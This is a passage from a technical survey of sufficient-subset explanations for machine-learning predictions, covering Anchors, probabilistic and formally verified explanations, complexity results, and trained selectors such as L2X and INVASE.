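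Forward search has a classical guarantee that depends on diminishing returns. If adding a feature never lowers the output, and never raises it more for a large subset than for a smaller subset contained in it, then k greedy steps achieve at least 63% of the largest gain possible with k features. XOR breaks the second condition, because x2 adds nothing by itself but adds 0.5 once x1 is present. Carter and colleagues consider assumptions of this kind inappropriate for trained models.

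### Anchors

Replacing the removed features with averages tests each subset on a single altered input. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) tests each candidate on many altered inputs. An *anchor* is a rule over a few features; as long as the rule holds, changing the other features almost never changes the prediction. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which the paper's model rates as positive, the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad".

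The *precision* of a rule A is the probability that an altered input z satisfying A gets the same prediction as the instance:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A).

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95. Among rules that meet this target, they prefer the one with the greatest *coverage*, the probability that an altered input satisfies the rule when nothing is held fixed. Conditions on numerical features can be ranges. For example, one anchor for a model that predicts loan repayment requires a credit score between 649 and 699 and a loan between $5,400 and $10,000. Such a rule also applies to other applicants, and its coverage indicates how many.

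The search starts with an empty rule. At each step, it forms every rule that adds one condition to the current rule and looks for the candidate with the highest precision, which it can only estimate by sampling. Taking a fixed number of samples from each candidate would waste queries on those that are clearly worse, so the search uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. The algorithm repeatedly samples from the candidate with the highest estimate and from the other candidate with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second can be better than the first by at most a small tolerance, and selects the first. If the selected candidate meets the precision target with high confidence, the search ends. Otherwise, that candidate becomes the current rule and the search adds another condition.

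*MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up the search, describes how the rule's precision tends to rise and its coverage falls as the rule grows. But coverage can take a lot of computation to calculate. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of anchors for text, the default software therefore minimises the rule's length instead, since shorter rules tend to have greater coverage.

The statistical guarantee is that, despite sampling error, the candidate chosen at each step is close to the most precise one at that step with high probability. The final rule may still be longer than necessary. Suppose the XOR model's prediction is whether the output is at least 1, which depends only on x1 and x2. Every rule with one condition has a precision of 0.5. If the search breaks the tie at random, it starts with the irrelevant x3 a third of the time and ends with all three features. Ribeiro and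 colleagues reduce this risk with *beam search*, which keeps several of the best candidates at each step instead of one.

Precision also depends on how the altered inputs are made. Ribeiro and colleagues use marginal removal for tables, and for images they cover everything outside the rule with another picture. *GANchors* (2019) objects that the resulting images do not resemble those the model was trained on. A precision of 0.95 on such images is weak evidence of how often the prediction would stay the same on real photographs.

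### Sampling from a model of the data

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, deal with this by fitting a model of the data and using it for conditional removal. Their data model is a *probabilistic circuit*, a type of model that allows exact calculation of many probabilities, including those of missing values given known ones. For an instance that the classifier labels positive, they look for the subset that solves

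maximise E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] subject to |S| ≤ k.

Ties between subsets are broken by choosing the one whose values are most probable in the data. This favours smaller subsets, because adding a feature can never make a subset's combination of values more probable.

The method maximises the expected score rather than the probability that the decision stays the same, which is what an anchor's precision estimates. That probability is hard to compute exactly, even for very simple models of the data, and it treats a score just above the decision threshold the same as a score of 0.99. Maximising the expected score avoids both problems and still guarantees a minimum probability of the same decision.

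To see why, let T be the decision threshold, U the highest score possible with the features in S fixed, and q the probability of the same decision. Scores below the threshold are less than T, and the others are at most U, so the expected score is at most (1 − q)·T + q·U. Rearranging gives

q ≥ (expected score − T) / (U − T).

With a threshold of 0.5, a maximum of 1 and an expected score of 0.9, the decision stays the same at least 80% of the time.

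Wang and colleagues use forward beam search, which takes about p·k·b evaluations if it keeps b subsets at each size. A beam of two solves the XOR example for k = 2, because it keeps x1 or x2 alongside x3 after the first step. If the model also had several features that each raised the output slightly, a beam this narrow would drop both x1 and x2.

In one test, the researchers explained a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s, using 50 images. They set the anchors' precision target to 0.95, but according to the probabilistic circuit, the decision stayed the same only 66% of the time with anchors. It stayed the same 86% of the time with the researchers' own subsets of the same length, and 99% of the time with their subsets of ten pixels. Part of this gap arises because the researchers used the same circuit to guide their search and to score the results. The gap disappeared on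 census data with 11 features, where the decision stayed the same 98% of the time with anchors averaging 2.0 features and 97% of the time with the new method's subsets averaging 2.2. Guaranteeing the same decision took 4.3 features on average.

### Requiring necessity as well

These methods check whether the listed features are enough, but not whether the omitted features would have been enough too. The combined problem in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* checks both. It minimises

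α·|f(x) − F(x_S)| + (1 − α)·|F(x_R) − average output|

over subsets up to a chosen size, where R is the set of features outside S and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on sufficiency. If the minimum is ε, the sufficiency error is at most ε/α and the necessity error at most ε/(1 − α).

This can change which features belong on the list, even at the same length. In the XOR example, the best sufficient pair is x1 and x2, which gives an output of 1.3, an error of 0.3 from the full output. Removing that pair leaves only x3 and gives an output of 1.1, which is also 0.3 from the average. The pair x1 and x3 has a larger sufficiency error of 0.5, but removing it leaves only x2 and brings the output exactly to the average. The combined error is therefore 0.3 for the first pair and 0.5·α for the second, so the second pair is better whenever α is below 0.6.

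It is also a top-two list by Shapley value. The list's second feature added nothing when the list was used as a sufficient subset, but as a necessary subset the list is perfect, because removing either half of an XOR pair destroys the effect of both. The paper proves a more general connection by treating S and R as two players in a game whose payoff is the closeness of the output to f(x). With α = 0.5, the Shapley value of S is at least the distance between f(x) and the average output, minus the combined error. A small combined error therefore guarantees S a large share of the credit.

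The researchers explained a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. Since they couldn't search every subset of pixels, they optimised a mask with values between 0 and 1, penalising large or ragged areas. In the scans they display, the sufficient subsets marked one or two of the bleeds but never all of them, because one visible bleed is enough for a positive prediction. A doctor who read a sufficient subset as a map of the injuries would therefore miss some of them. The necessary subsets included at least part of every bleed, and the combined subsets were almost identical to the necessary ones.

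Necessity was harder to achieve in a second experiment, on a network that detects smiles. The sufficient subset was the mouth. When the researchers kept the rest of the face and used a generative model to fill in the mouth, the model consistently produced a smile, presumably because the rest of the face still suggested one. The necessary subset also included the dimples and eyes. Even with all three removed, about half of the generated faces were smiling.

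### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

A subset can pass a sufficiency test and still make no sense to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and the larger ImageNet benchmark. They call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. The networks they tested were convolutional designs from the mid-2010s, so the results may not hold for newer image models.

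On CIFAR-10, they used backward selection and found that fewer than 5% of an image's pixels were enough, on average, for a network to be 99% confident. They then kept 5% of each image's pixels, set the rest to zero, and measured accuracy. They also trained new networks on only these sparse images. The table gives the results for one network design, ResNet18.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
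|---|---|---|
| complete | complete | 95.2% |
| complete | 5% of pixels, by backward selection | 94.8% |
| complete | 5% of pixels, at random | 10.1% |
| 5% by backward selection | 5% by backward selection | 95.0% |
| 5% at random | 5% at random | 51.3% |

Four people classified 100 sparse images that the networks had originally classified correctly and with confidence. Their average accuracy was 19%, while people score about 94% on complete CIFAR-10 images.

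Full backward selection would be too slow for ImageNet, because an image of 200 by 200 pixels would need about 800 million queries. Carter and colleagues instead used the model's gradient to decide which pixels to mask and masked many at once. On average, 9% of an image was enough for the model to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often outside the object. The subset for a traffic light was in the sky, and the one for a pizza was on the plate's outline and the table.

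Carter and colleagues attribute these results to the networks and their training data. They argue that if a network relies on scattered pixels, a faithful explanation has to show them, and a method that favours sensible-looking features would hide the problem. Backward selection sometimes returns sensible subsets. In the earlier paper, they applied it to networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA, and its subsets matched the known binding patterns better than the other methods' lists did. Subset size also provides some information about the model. Correctly classified images had larger sufficient subsets than misclassified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images and so should have needed more pixels for them.

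But training new networks on the sparse images doesn't prove that the pixel values carry all that information. The original network had the whole image available during backward selection, and the search kept the pixels that best supported that network's predicted class. The positions of the pixels can therefore leak the class. Networks trained on random pixels, whose positions reveal nothing about the class, reached 51%, five times better than guessing. A few pixels therefore do contain real information, but leakage may explain part of the rise from 51% to 95%.

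The chosen pixels also depend heavily on the network. One ResNet18 classified its own sparse images with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained separately, reached only 25.8% on the same images. Carter and colleagues conclude that there are many different patterns a network can learn to rely on. Another possibility is that the search exploits how a particular network responds to nearly blank images, which were absent from its training data. Training with random pixels blanked out led to larger sufficient subsets, as expected under both explanations. It also raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images from 75% to 80%, which fits the view that the original network had learned fragile patterns.

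The location of the selected pixels partly reflects the search method, so it is limited evidence of what the network relies on. On ImageNet the pixels were concentrated along the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on backgrounds. But the gradient-based search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where ordinary backward selection found different subsets that were equally sufficient. With one network, ordinary backward selection also left a cluster of pixels along the bottom border because of the way it broke ties.

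The experiments do expose a fault in the networks, which give near-certain predictions for images that people can't classify. A network that had learned to recognise a traffic light shouldn't predict one with 90% confidence from sky alone. But this doesn't show that the sky determined the prediction for the full photograph, where the traffic light was also visible. Testing that would require removing the chosen pixels and checking whether the prediction changed.

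## Subsets that provably fix the prediction

Backward selection tests a subset on one altered input, and anchors test it on a random sample, so both can miss an altered input that changes the prediction. Methods from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, rule out such inputs within a stated region. They hold the features in S at the instance's values, let the other features vary over that region, and prove that the model returns the same class throughout.

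For a classifier f and an instance x, S is sufficient in this sense if

f(z) = f(x) for every z in the region with z_S = x_S.

The region can be all possible inputs or only those in which every feature is within ε of its value in x. Unlike the removal rules described earlier, this definition uses the worst case, so a single combination of values that changes the class disqualifies S.

### Prime implicants

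The idea comes from logic, where an *implicant* of a yes/no formula is a set of conditions that guarantees the answer yes. An implicant is *prime* if dropping any condition would lose the guarantee. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that answers yes when E AND (NOT F OR G OR W) is true. The set "E, not F, and G" is an implicant, but it isn't prime because "E and not F" is enough to guarantee a yes. This shorter set is prime because neither of its conditions is enough alone.

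*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) used prime implicants to explain individual decisions. One example is a probabilistic classifier for university admissions with four yes/no features: work experience, first-time applicant, passed the entrance exam, and good grades. It admits anyone whose estimated probability of admission is at least 50%.

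For an applicant with all four features, work experience and good grades are enough to fix the decision, because every applicant who has both gets a probability of at least 90%, even after failing the exam and applying before. Shih and colleagues' table of all 16 possible applicants contains two more minimal subsets for the same decision: (1) first-time applicant, exam and grades, and (2) work experience, first-time applicant and exam. Both are longer than the first subset, but dropping any feature from either would allow a rejection.

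To find such subsets, the researchers converted the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that reaches the same decision as the classifier on every input and allows fast logical queries. The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for classifiers of modest size. Later work on neural networks mostly queries the network directly. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) notes that "PI-explanation", "sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation" all mean the same thing.

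### Remove and verify

The standard algorithm starts with every feature in S and goes through them one at a time. For each feature, it uses a *verifier* to check whether the class could change if that feature varied along with all those already removed from S. If the verifier proves that it couldn't, the algorithm removes the feature permanently. Otherwise the feature stays in S.

The algorithm needs to test each feature only once, because if freeing a feature can change the class while few others are free, it can still do so when more are free. A digit image with 784 pixels therefore takes 784 queries, compared with 307,720 for backward selection. But each query requires a proof instead of a single run of the model.

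*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a proof with a tiny network that has three inputs and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), the classes score 15 and 46, so the network predicts the second. To test whether features 2 and 3 are sufficient, the verifier keeps them at 1, lets feature 1 range from 0 to 1, and computes the range of every neuron. One hidden neuron adds twice feature 1, twice feature 2 and once feature 3, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying these ranges through to the output gives 15 to 22 for the first class and 46 to 55 for the second. The two ranges don't overlap, so the second class always scores higher and the subset is sufficient.

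In larger networks, the calculated ranges are often too wide to settle the question, so the verifier splits the question into cases. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit gives two cases. The number of cases can double with every unit the verifier splits, and the problem is NP-hard, so verifiers run with a time limit.

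Timeouts make the explanations longer, because the algorithm keeps any feature it can't prove is safe to vary. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows this on a network with nine inputs. The verifier finds an input that changes the class when feature 6 varies, but runs out of time on features 7 and 9. The usual algorithm reports all three, although 7 and 9 may be irrelevant. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, the reported subset covered so much of the image that it was of little use.

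De Palma and colleagues propose labelling each feature as proven safe to vary, known to allow a change of class, or undecided. They also let the undecided features vary in later queries, which makes it easier to find inputs that change the class. In the small example, features 6, 8 and 9 are now known to allow a change of class, and only 7 is undecided. The list is longer than before, but a reader can see that 7 is on it only because of a timeout. On the digit image, the pixels known to allow a change of class formed a small group that suggested a recognisable change to the digit.

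### Minimal is not smallest

Even with a perfect verifier, the result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. Take the model

f = (x1 AND x2) OR x3

and the instance (1, 1, 1), with every combination of values allowed. Suppose the algorithm tries x3 first. With x1 and x2 still fixed at 1, the output is 1 whatever x3 is, so x3 goes. Now neither x1 nor x2 can go, since changing either one and setting x3 to 0 gives an output of 0. The result is {x1, x2}.

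If the algorithm tries x1 first, it can free x1 because x3 is still fixed at 1. It can free x2 for the same reason, and the result is {x3}. Both subsets are minimal, but {x3} is the smallest. Four of the six possible orders lead to it, all except the two that begin with x3.

A common remedy is to first try the features that influence the output least. This rule of thumb gives uneven results, as the experiments below show.

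Finding the smallest subset is much harder than finding a minimal one. The question is whether there is a subset of at most d features such that the predicted class stays the same for *all* values of the other features. Checking a proposed subset means ruling out every combination of those values that would change the class, which is itself a hard problem, whereas a proposed solution to an ordinary NP problem, such as filling in a large sudoku, is easy to check. Questions with this "there is one such that for all" structure make up a complexity class called Σ₂ᵖ, and a problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class.

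Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest subset is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that this means, under standard assumptions, the search needs exponentially many verifier queries in the worst case, even if each query is answered instantly. Finding a minimal subset takes only one query per feature.

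*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) finds the same problem in ensembles, in which several simple models vote. For one decision tree, checking a subset is quick, though finding the smallest is NP-hard. For an ensemble of trees, even checking a subset is intractable in general, and finding the smallest is as hard as it is for neural networks. Making the individual trees small doesn't help.

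Using fewer trees makes these subsets easier to find. An ensemble's output depends only on which leaf the input reaches in each tree, so k trees with m leaves each allow at most m^k combinations. Three trees with 50 leaves give at most 125,000, few enough for a computer to go through, while 100 such trees give up to 50^100. For a fixed number of trees, finding a minimal subset therefore takes polynomial time. Finding the smallest remains NP-hard, but solvers used for other NP problems can then be applied to it. The paper's advice is to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. Small ensembles of linear models don't have the same advantage. The smallest subset is easy to find for one linear model, but even checking a subset is hard when just two of them vote.

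These results describe the worst case, so particular instances may be much easier.

### Shrinking the network

Besides training networks to output their own sufficient subsets, researchers have tried to reduce the computation each proof needs or to use models whose structure makes the search easier.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation needed for the proofs. The method merges neurons that behave similarly and tracks the error this introduces, so the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. A subset that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original, but the reverse isn't always true. In the three-input example, feature 3 alone is sufficient for the original network, but merging all three hidden neurons gives class ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap. The method then *refines* the network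 by separating some of the merged neurons. With only two neurons merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, so they prove that feature 3 is sufficient.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German road signs (GTSRB). The table gives the average time per image. It also gives the average subset size when they stopped both methods after 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

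| Images | Time, original network | Time, merged neurons | Size at limit, original network | Size at limit, merged neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Given enough time, both methods reach the same subset, so the gain is in speed. Even the faster method takes almost three hours for a road sign, and 204 pixels is still a lot for explaining the prediction for a digit.

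The same experiments checked how often methods that need less computation produce subsets that pass the formal test. Anchors passed for 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the road signs, and Carter and colleagues' backward selection passed for 22%, 0% and 6%. Neither method guarantees that its subsets will pass. With an anchor of 95% precision, the prediction can change on one altered input in twenty, while a subset fails the formal test if there is a single such input anywhere in the region. The results show that an anchor's high estimated precision doesn't guarantee that the prediction will stay the same.

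### Models that add up

A *neural additive model* passes each feature through its own small neural network and adds up the results. For a yes/no decision, the prediction is yes if the total reaches a threshold. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) showed that the smallest subset is easy to find for these models, because how far each feature can lower the total doesn't depend on the other features.

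The earlier example shows why. The formula (x1 AND x2) OR x3 gives the same answers as the rule x1 + x2 + 2·x3 ≥ 2. At (1, 1, 1) the total is 4, a margin of 2 above the threshold. Freeing either x1 or x2 can lower the total by 1, and freeing x3 can lower it by 2. Freeing x1 and x2 first uses up the margin, so only x3 has to stay fixed. Freeing x3 first also uses up the margin, so both x1 and x2 have to stay fixed. For an additive model, freeing features in order, from the one that can lower the total least to the one that can lower it most, always gives the smallest subset.

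When the parts are neural networks, calculating exactly how much each feature could reduce the margin would take too long. The algorithm instead uses a verifier to find upper and lower bounds on each reduction, and narrows them until the ranking is clear. This takes relatively little computation because each part is a small network with one input, and the parts can run in parallel. A binary search through the ranking then finds the point at which the margin reaches zero, with far fewer queries to the full model than one per feature.

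The researchers compared this with remove-and-verify on one medical and two credit datasets. The table gives the average subset size and the average time.

| Method | Breast Cancer | CREDIT | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest subset | 4.0 (36 s) | 3.8 (133 s) | 5.6 (318 s) |
| Remove-and-verify, fixed order | 16.6 (635 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 15.6 (146 s) |
| Remove-and-verify, least sensitive first | 16.3 (637 s) | 3.8 (408 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

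Trying the least sensitive features first came close to the optimum on the CREDIT data and made almost no difference on the breast cancer data. The new algorithm was slower than both alternatives on HELOC but produced much shorter lists.

They also replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced test points for each query. This took about 5 to 7 seconds per instance and gave even shorter lists, averaging 2.7 and 3.0 features on the two credit datasets. But only 31% and 25% of those lists were sufficient. The test points missed narrow dips in the feature curves, so the search freed features it should have kept.

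### Adding interactions

Additive models can't represent XOR or any other interaction between features, which can make them less accurate. On a dataset of Californian house prices, for example, Refaeli and colleagues raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.9% by adding a small network for every pair of features. They also proved that with interactions, finding the smallest subset is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if each interaction involves at most a fixed number of features.

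One free feature can affect several parts of the sum at once, so its effects no longer simply add up. Refaeli and colleagues offer two solutions. One is a stricter test, *strong sufficiency*, in which a free feature may take a different value in each part of the sum. In their example, x2 appears in two parts. If x2 is 0, the parts give −2 and 3, and if x2 is 1, they give 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so x2 can vary without changing the class. Under the stricter test, each part takes its worst value, −2, so the total is −4 and the subset fails. Any subset that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a shorter sufficient subset may fail the test.

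The other way is to train the model so that features interact only within small, separate groups. Each group then acts like a single part of an additive model, and the algorithm finds the true smallest subset. On all nine datasets tested, these subsets were smaller on average than those from remove-and-verify. The difference was large on HELOC, where the smallest subsets contained 21% of the features and remove-and-verify kept 55% or 62%, depending on the order of removal. It was negligible for house prices, at 15.7% against 15.8% for the better order. Remove-and-verify averaged 50 minutes or more per applicant on HELOC, close to the one-hour limit, so some of its subsets may be large because it ran out of time.

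Larger interactions soon take too long to compute. On bicycle hire data, the average time rose from about 4 minutes with pairs to 15 minutes with groups of three. With groups of four, the algorithm finished within an hour for only 32% of the instances.

For one patient in the paper whom the model classifies as free of heart disease, the strong-sufficiency method returns five features: chest-pain type, resting ECG, exercise-induced angina, the slope of one segment of the ECG, and thalassemia status. Remove-and-verify returns eight. The paper says that no list of four or fewer exists, but the method proves only that no such list passes its stricter test. That test can produce longer lists than necessary. On a diabetes dataset small enough for an exhaustive search, the strong-sufficiency lists averaged 0.82 features, while the true smallest lists averaged 0.62.

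### Does the guarantee cover too much?

A common criticism of these explanations is that their requirement is too strict. The subset must guarantee the same prediction for every combination of values of the other features, including many that never occur, so it may need to be large.

The running example, x1 + x2 + 1.5·x3 with x2 a copy of x1, shows both problems. Suppose the model says yes when the sum is at least 2, and the instance is again (1, 1, 1). If all values are allowed, x1 isn't sufficient, because x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 would bring the sum down to 1, and the smallest sufficient subsets have two features. But x2 can't be 0 when x1 is 1. Among inputs that can occur, fixing x1 guarantees a sum of at least 2, so x1 alone is enough and a second feature is needed only to rule out impossible inputs.

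Restricting the region makes the lists shorter. For Refaeli and colleagues' 13-feature heart disease model, the average list had about eight features when the continuous measurements could take any value in the range of the training data, and about four when they could move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

But a small region also changes what the subset explains. The exhaustive search on the diabetes data also used the small region, and its smallest subsets averaged 0.62 features. Since sizes are whole numbers, at least 38% of the patients must have had an empty list. For them, no allowed change could alter the class, so nothing needed to stay fixed. That is useful evidence of the prediction's stability, but it doesn't tell a patient what the prediction was based on. Likewise, if a bank approves a loan because the applicant earns twice the required income, and the region allows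 changes of up to 10%, income never appears on the list. A small region can also still include impossible inputs, because correlated features can move in opposite directions within it.

Covering strange inputs helps when someone might produce them on purpose. People trying to fool a fraud detector, for example, can enter values that were rare in past data. For an ordinary applicant who wants to understand a refusal, the extra features mostly make the explanation harder to follow.

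The other reply to the criticism is to ask for a high probability instead of certainty. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call S δ-sufficient if

P(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ,

with z drawn from a chosen distribution. This is close to an anchor's precision. If the distribution describes the data well, impossible inputs have no weight, and x1 alone passes in the running example even with δ = 1. If it treats the features as independent, as many of the theoretical results do, the impossible inputs are back.

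Relaxing the guarantee makes the search harder, because fixing another feature can now lower the probability. For example, a model might have three independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and output 0 when exactly two of them are 1 and output 1 otherwise. The instance is (1, 1, 1) and δ is 0.6. Freeing any one feature lowers the probability to 0.5, so remove-and-verify stops immediately and reports all three. But with nothing fixed, the probability is 5/8, or 0.625, so the empty subset is sufficient.

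For a single decision tree, a minimal subset is easy to find when the guarantee is absolute. According to Bassan, Huang and Katz, Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding one is NP-hard when the guarantee is probabilistic. Bassan, Huang and Katz add that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for neural networks or tree ensembles can guarantee a subset within any fixed factor of the smallest size. They also show that the difficulty is specific to explaining one prediction. If the probability is averaged over all instances, fixing more features never lowers it, and removing features one at a time leads to a minimal subset, but that subset is a single list for the whole dataset. For an individual prediction, accepting a 95% probability instead of certainty may allow a much shorter list, but in general there is no known efficient way to find one that is provably minimal.

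## Training a network to choose the features

Greedy searches and formal proofs start again with every new instance, which can take hundreds of thousands of queries or hours of computation, and the resulting list may still be longer than necessary. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proved that finding the smallest sufficient subset for a neural network is NP-hard, even when a fixed baseline replaces the removed features. It is also NP-hard to guarantee a list within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, where n is the number of features and ε is any number above zero. Listing all n features already comes within a factor of n, so no efficient search can guarantee much better in the worst case, unless P = NP.

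An alternative is to train a neural network, the *selector*, to map an instance directly to a subset of its features. Training takes many runs, but each explanation afterwards takes a single pass through the selector. There are no known correct subsets to train it on, so the usual design adds a second network, the *predictor*, which receives only the selected features and predicts the label. If the predictor does well, the selected features were informative, and training adjusts the selector to make similar choices more often.

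Unlike a search, which tests its subset on the instance in question, a selector relies on what it learned from other instances, so it can choose the wrong features for an unusual one. Running the model once more on only the selected features would catch many of these errors and takes little computation.

### How L2X learns to select

Chen, Song and colleagues designed L2X to explain a classifier that has already been trained. L2X trains on unlabelled inputs, using the classifier's output probabilities as labels. For each instance, it aims to choose the k features that maximize I(X_S; Y), the mutual information between the selected features and the classifier's answer. Calculating this directly would require p(Y | x_S) for every possible subset, and there are more than 10^19 ways to choose ten words from a 400-word review.

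L2X therefore maximises a lower bound. The mutual information is

I(X_S; Y) = E[log p(Y | X_S)] + H(Y),

where H(Y) is the overall uncertainty in the classifier's answers, which the selector can't change. If the predictor's estimate q replaces the unknown p, the result can only be smaller:

I(X_S; Y) ≥ E[log q(Y | X_S)] + H(Y).

The gap is the average KL divergence from q to p, so it is zero when the predictor is exactly right. Suppose the two labels are equally common and a yes/no feature matches the label 80% of the time. The feature carries 0.28 bits of information, but if the predictor gives only 60% probability to the label the feature indicates, the bound is 0.15 bits. An inaccurate predictor can therefore make a good subset look poor, and the selector will favour features that the predictor has learned to use. The bound also counts anything the predictor can infer from *which* features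 are blank, which makes leakage possible.

A single predictor network handles all subsets, with zeros in place of the missing features. Each feature is either chosen or not, so a slight change in the selector's weights usually leaves the subset unchanged, and there is no gradient to guide adjustments to the weights. Chen and colleagues address this with the *Gumbel-softmax trick*, which replaces the hard choice with a smooth approximation.

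1. The selector gives each feature i a weight, which acts as the probability p_i of drawing that feature.
2. L2X adds random noise G_i = −log(−log u_i) to log p_i, where u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. The feature with the highest total is then a random draw with exactly the probabilities p_i.
3. Instead of taking the highest total, L2X gives every feature a share between 0 and 1:

   C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ).

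4. It repeats the draw k times, keeps each feature's largest share, and multiplies the feature's value by that share before passing it to the predictor.

The *temperature* τ controls how close the shares come to selecting a single feature. If three features have totals of 1, 0.8 and −0.5, their shares are 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, the shares are 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero. Since the shares change smoothly with the weights, ordinary gradient descent can train both networks together.

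The k draws are independent, so they can pick the same feature more than once. Even in the best case for selecting ten particular words, where each has a probability of 0.1, ten draws contain only about 6.5 different words on average. The predictor therefore trains mostly on fewer features than the explanation will contain. To explain an instance, L2X drops the noise and reports the k features with the largest weights.

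### What the tests of L2X found

Chen and colleagues first trained small neural networks on four synthetic datasets, including the switch-feature dataset described earlier. In the other three, the same features matter for every instance. One is a continuous version of XOR, in which the label depends on the product of two features. In another, "orange skin", the label depends on the sum of four squared features, and in the last it depends on a sum of four different functions.

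The researchers compared L2X with LIME, SHAP and three methods that use the network's gradients or internal activations, scoring each by how highly it ranked the true features. L2X ranked them highest on the switch-feature and four-function datasets. It tied for first with SHAP and the network-based DeepLIFT on XOR, and nearly every method was close to perfect on orange skin. L2X had an advantage because the researchers set k to the true number of features, which nobody knows in practice. Explaining 10,000 instances took less time with L2X than with LIME or SHAP, even including its training time, but the training would hardly be worthwhile for a handful of instances.

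They then used L2X to explain a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, choosing ten words per review. To test these words, the researchers blanked out the rest and ran the original network again. Its classification stayed the same for 90.8% of reviews, a measure they call *post-hoc accuracy*. This is a better test than using L2X's own predictor, which was trained alongside the selector and could have learned to infer the classification from which words were selected.

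In the human test, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the sentiment of 500 reviews from the ten words alone. Their averaged judgements agreed with the network 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read the whole review in an earlier study, so ten words appeared to work as well as the full text. But the workers could also call a review neutral, and Chen and colleagues put those reviews in neither class when computing accuracy. If they left these out of the total, 84.4% overstates how often the words made the sentiment clear. The test also measures only whether people can guess the network's answer, not whether they understand how the network reached it.

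For a second network, selecting one sentence from each review gave a post-hoc accuracy of about 85% and human agreement of 77.4%. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, four of the 49 patches in each image were enough to preserve 95.8% of a network's answers. These 2018 experiments used small networks, but they showed that a selector could produce useful short lists in a single pass.

### INVASE and lists of different lengths

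A fixed k can pad a list with unnecessary features, which Pranoy Panda (2021), in a literature survey on *INVASE*, calls over-explanation. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the length vary by charging for each feature. Their selector minimises the average of

KL(p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x_S)) + λ|S|,

where the first term measures how much the answer changes when only S is visible, and λ is the price of a feature.

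For example, a model might have three independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and output 1 only if all three are 1. For the instance (1, 1, 1), each feature removes one bit of uncertainty, so all three are worth reporting if the penalty per feature, λ, is below one bit. For (0, 1, 1), the first feature alone determines the output, but knowing it removes only 0.19 bits because 0 already had a probability of 7/8. At λ = 0.1, the best lists have three features and one feature respectively, so a fixed k of two would be wrong for both. At λ = 0.5, the second list is empty because the prediction was already likely, and the empty list itself reveals that the output is 0.

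INVASE's selector produces a separate probability s_i for each feature and includes or omits each one independently. The probability of a particular subset S is

π(S | x) = Π_{i in S} s_i · Π_{i not in S} (1 − s_i),

so nothing fixes its size. INVASE also keeps the choice hard: the predictor gets the exact values of the selected features and a record of which ones they are, but nothing of the rest.

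Without smooth shares, gradients can't pass through the selection, so Yoon and colleagues use *actor–critic* training, a technique from reinforcement learning. The selector is the actor, and it tries out random subsets. The critic consists of two networks, the predictor and a *baseline network* that sees every feature. For an instance with label y, the score of a subset is

ℓ(x, S) = −log predictor(y | x_S) + log baseline(y | x),

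the predictor's loss minus the baseline's loss. If both networks are accurate, this averages out to the KL divergence. Training then changes the selector's parameters in the direction opposite to

E[(ℓ(x, S) + λ|S|) · ∇log π(S | x)],

which makes subsets with low cost more probable and those with high cost less so. *Uncertainty-aware INVASE* (2021) gives a version for numerical outcomes, in which prediction errors replace the log probabilities.

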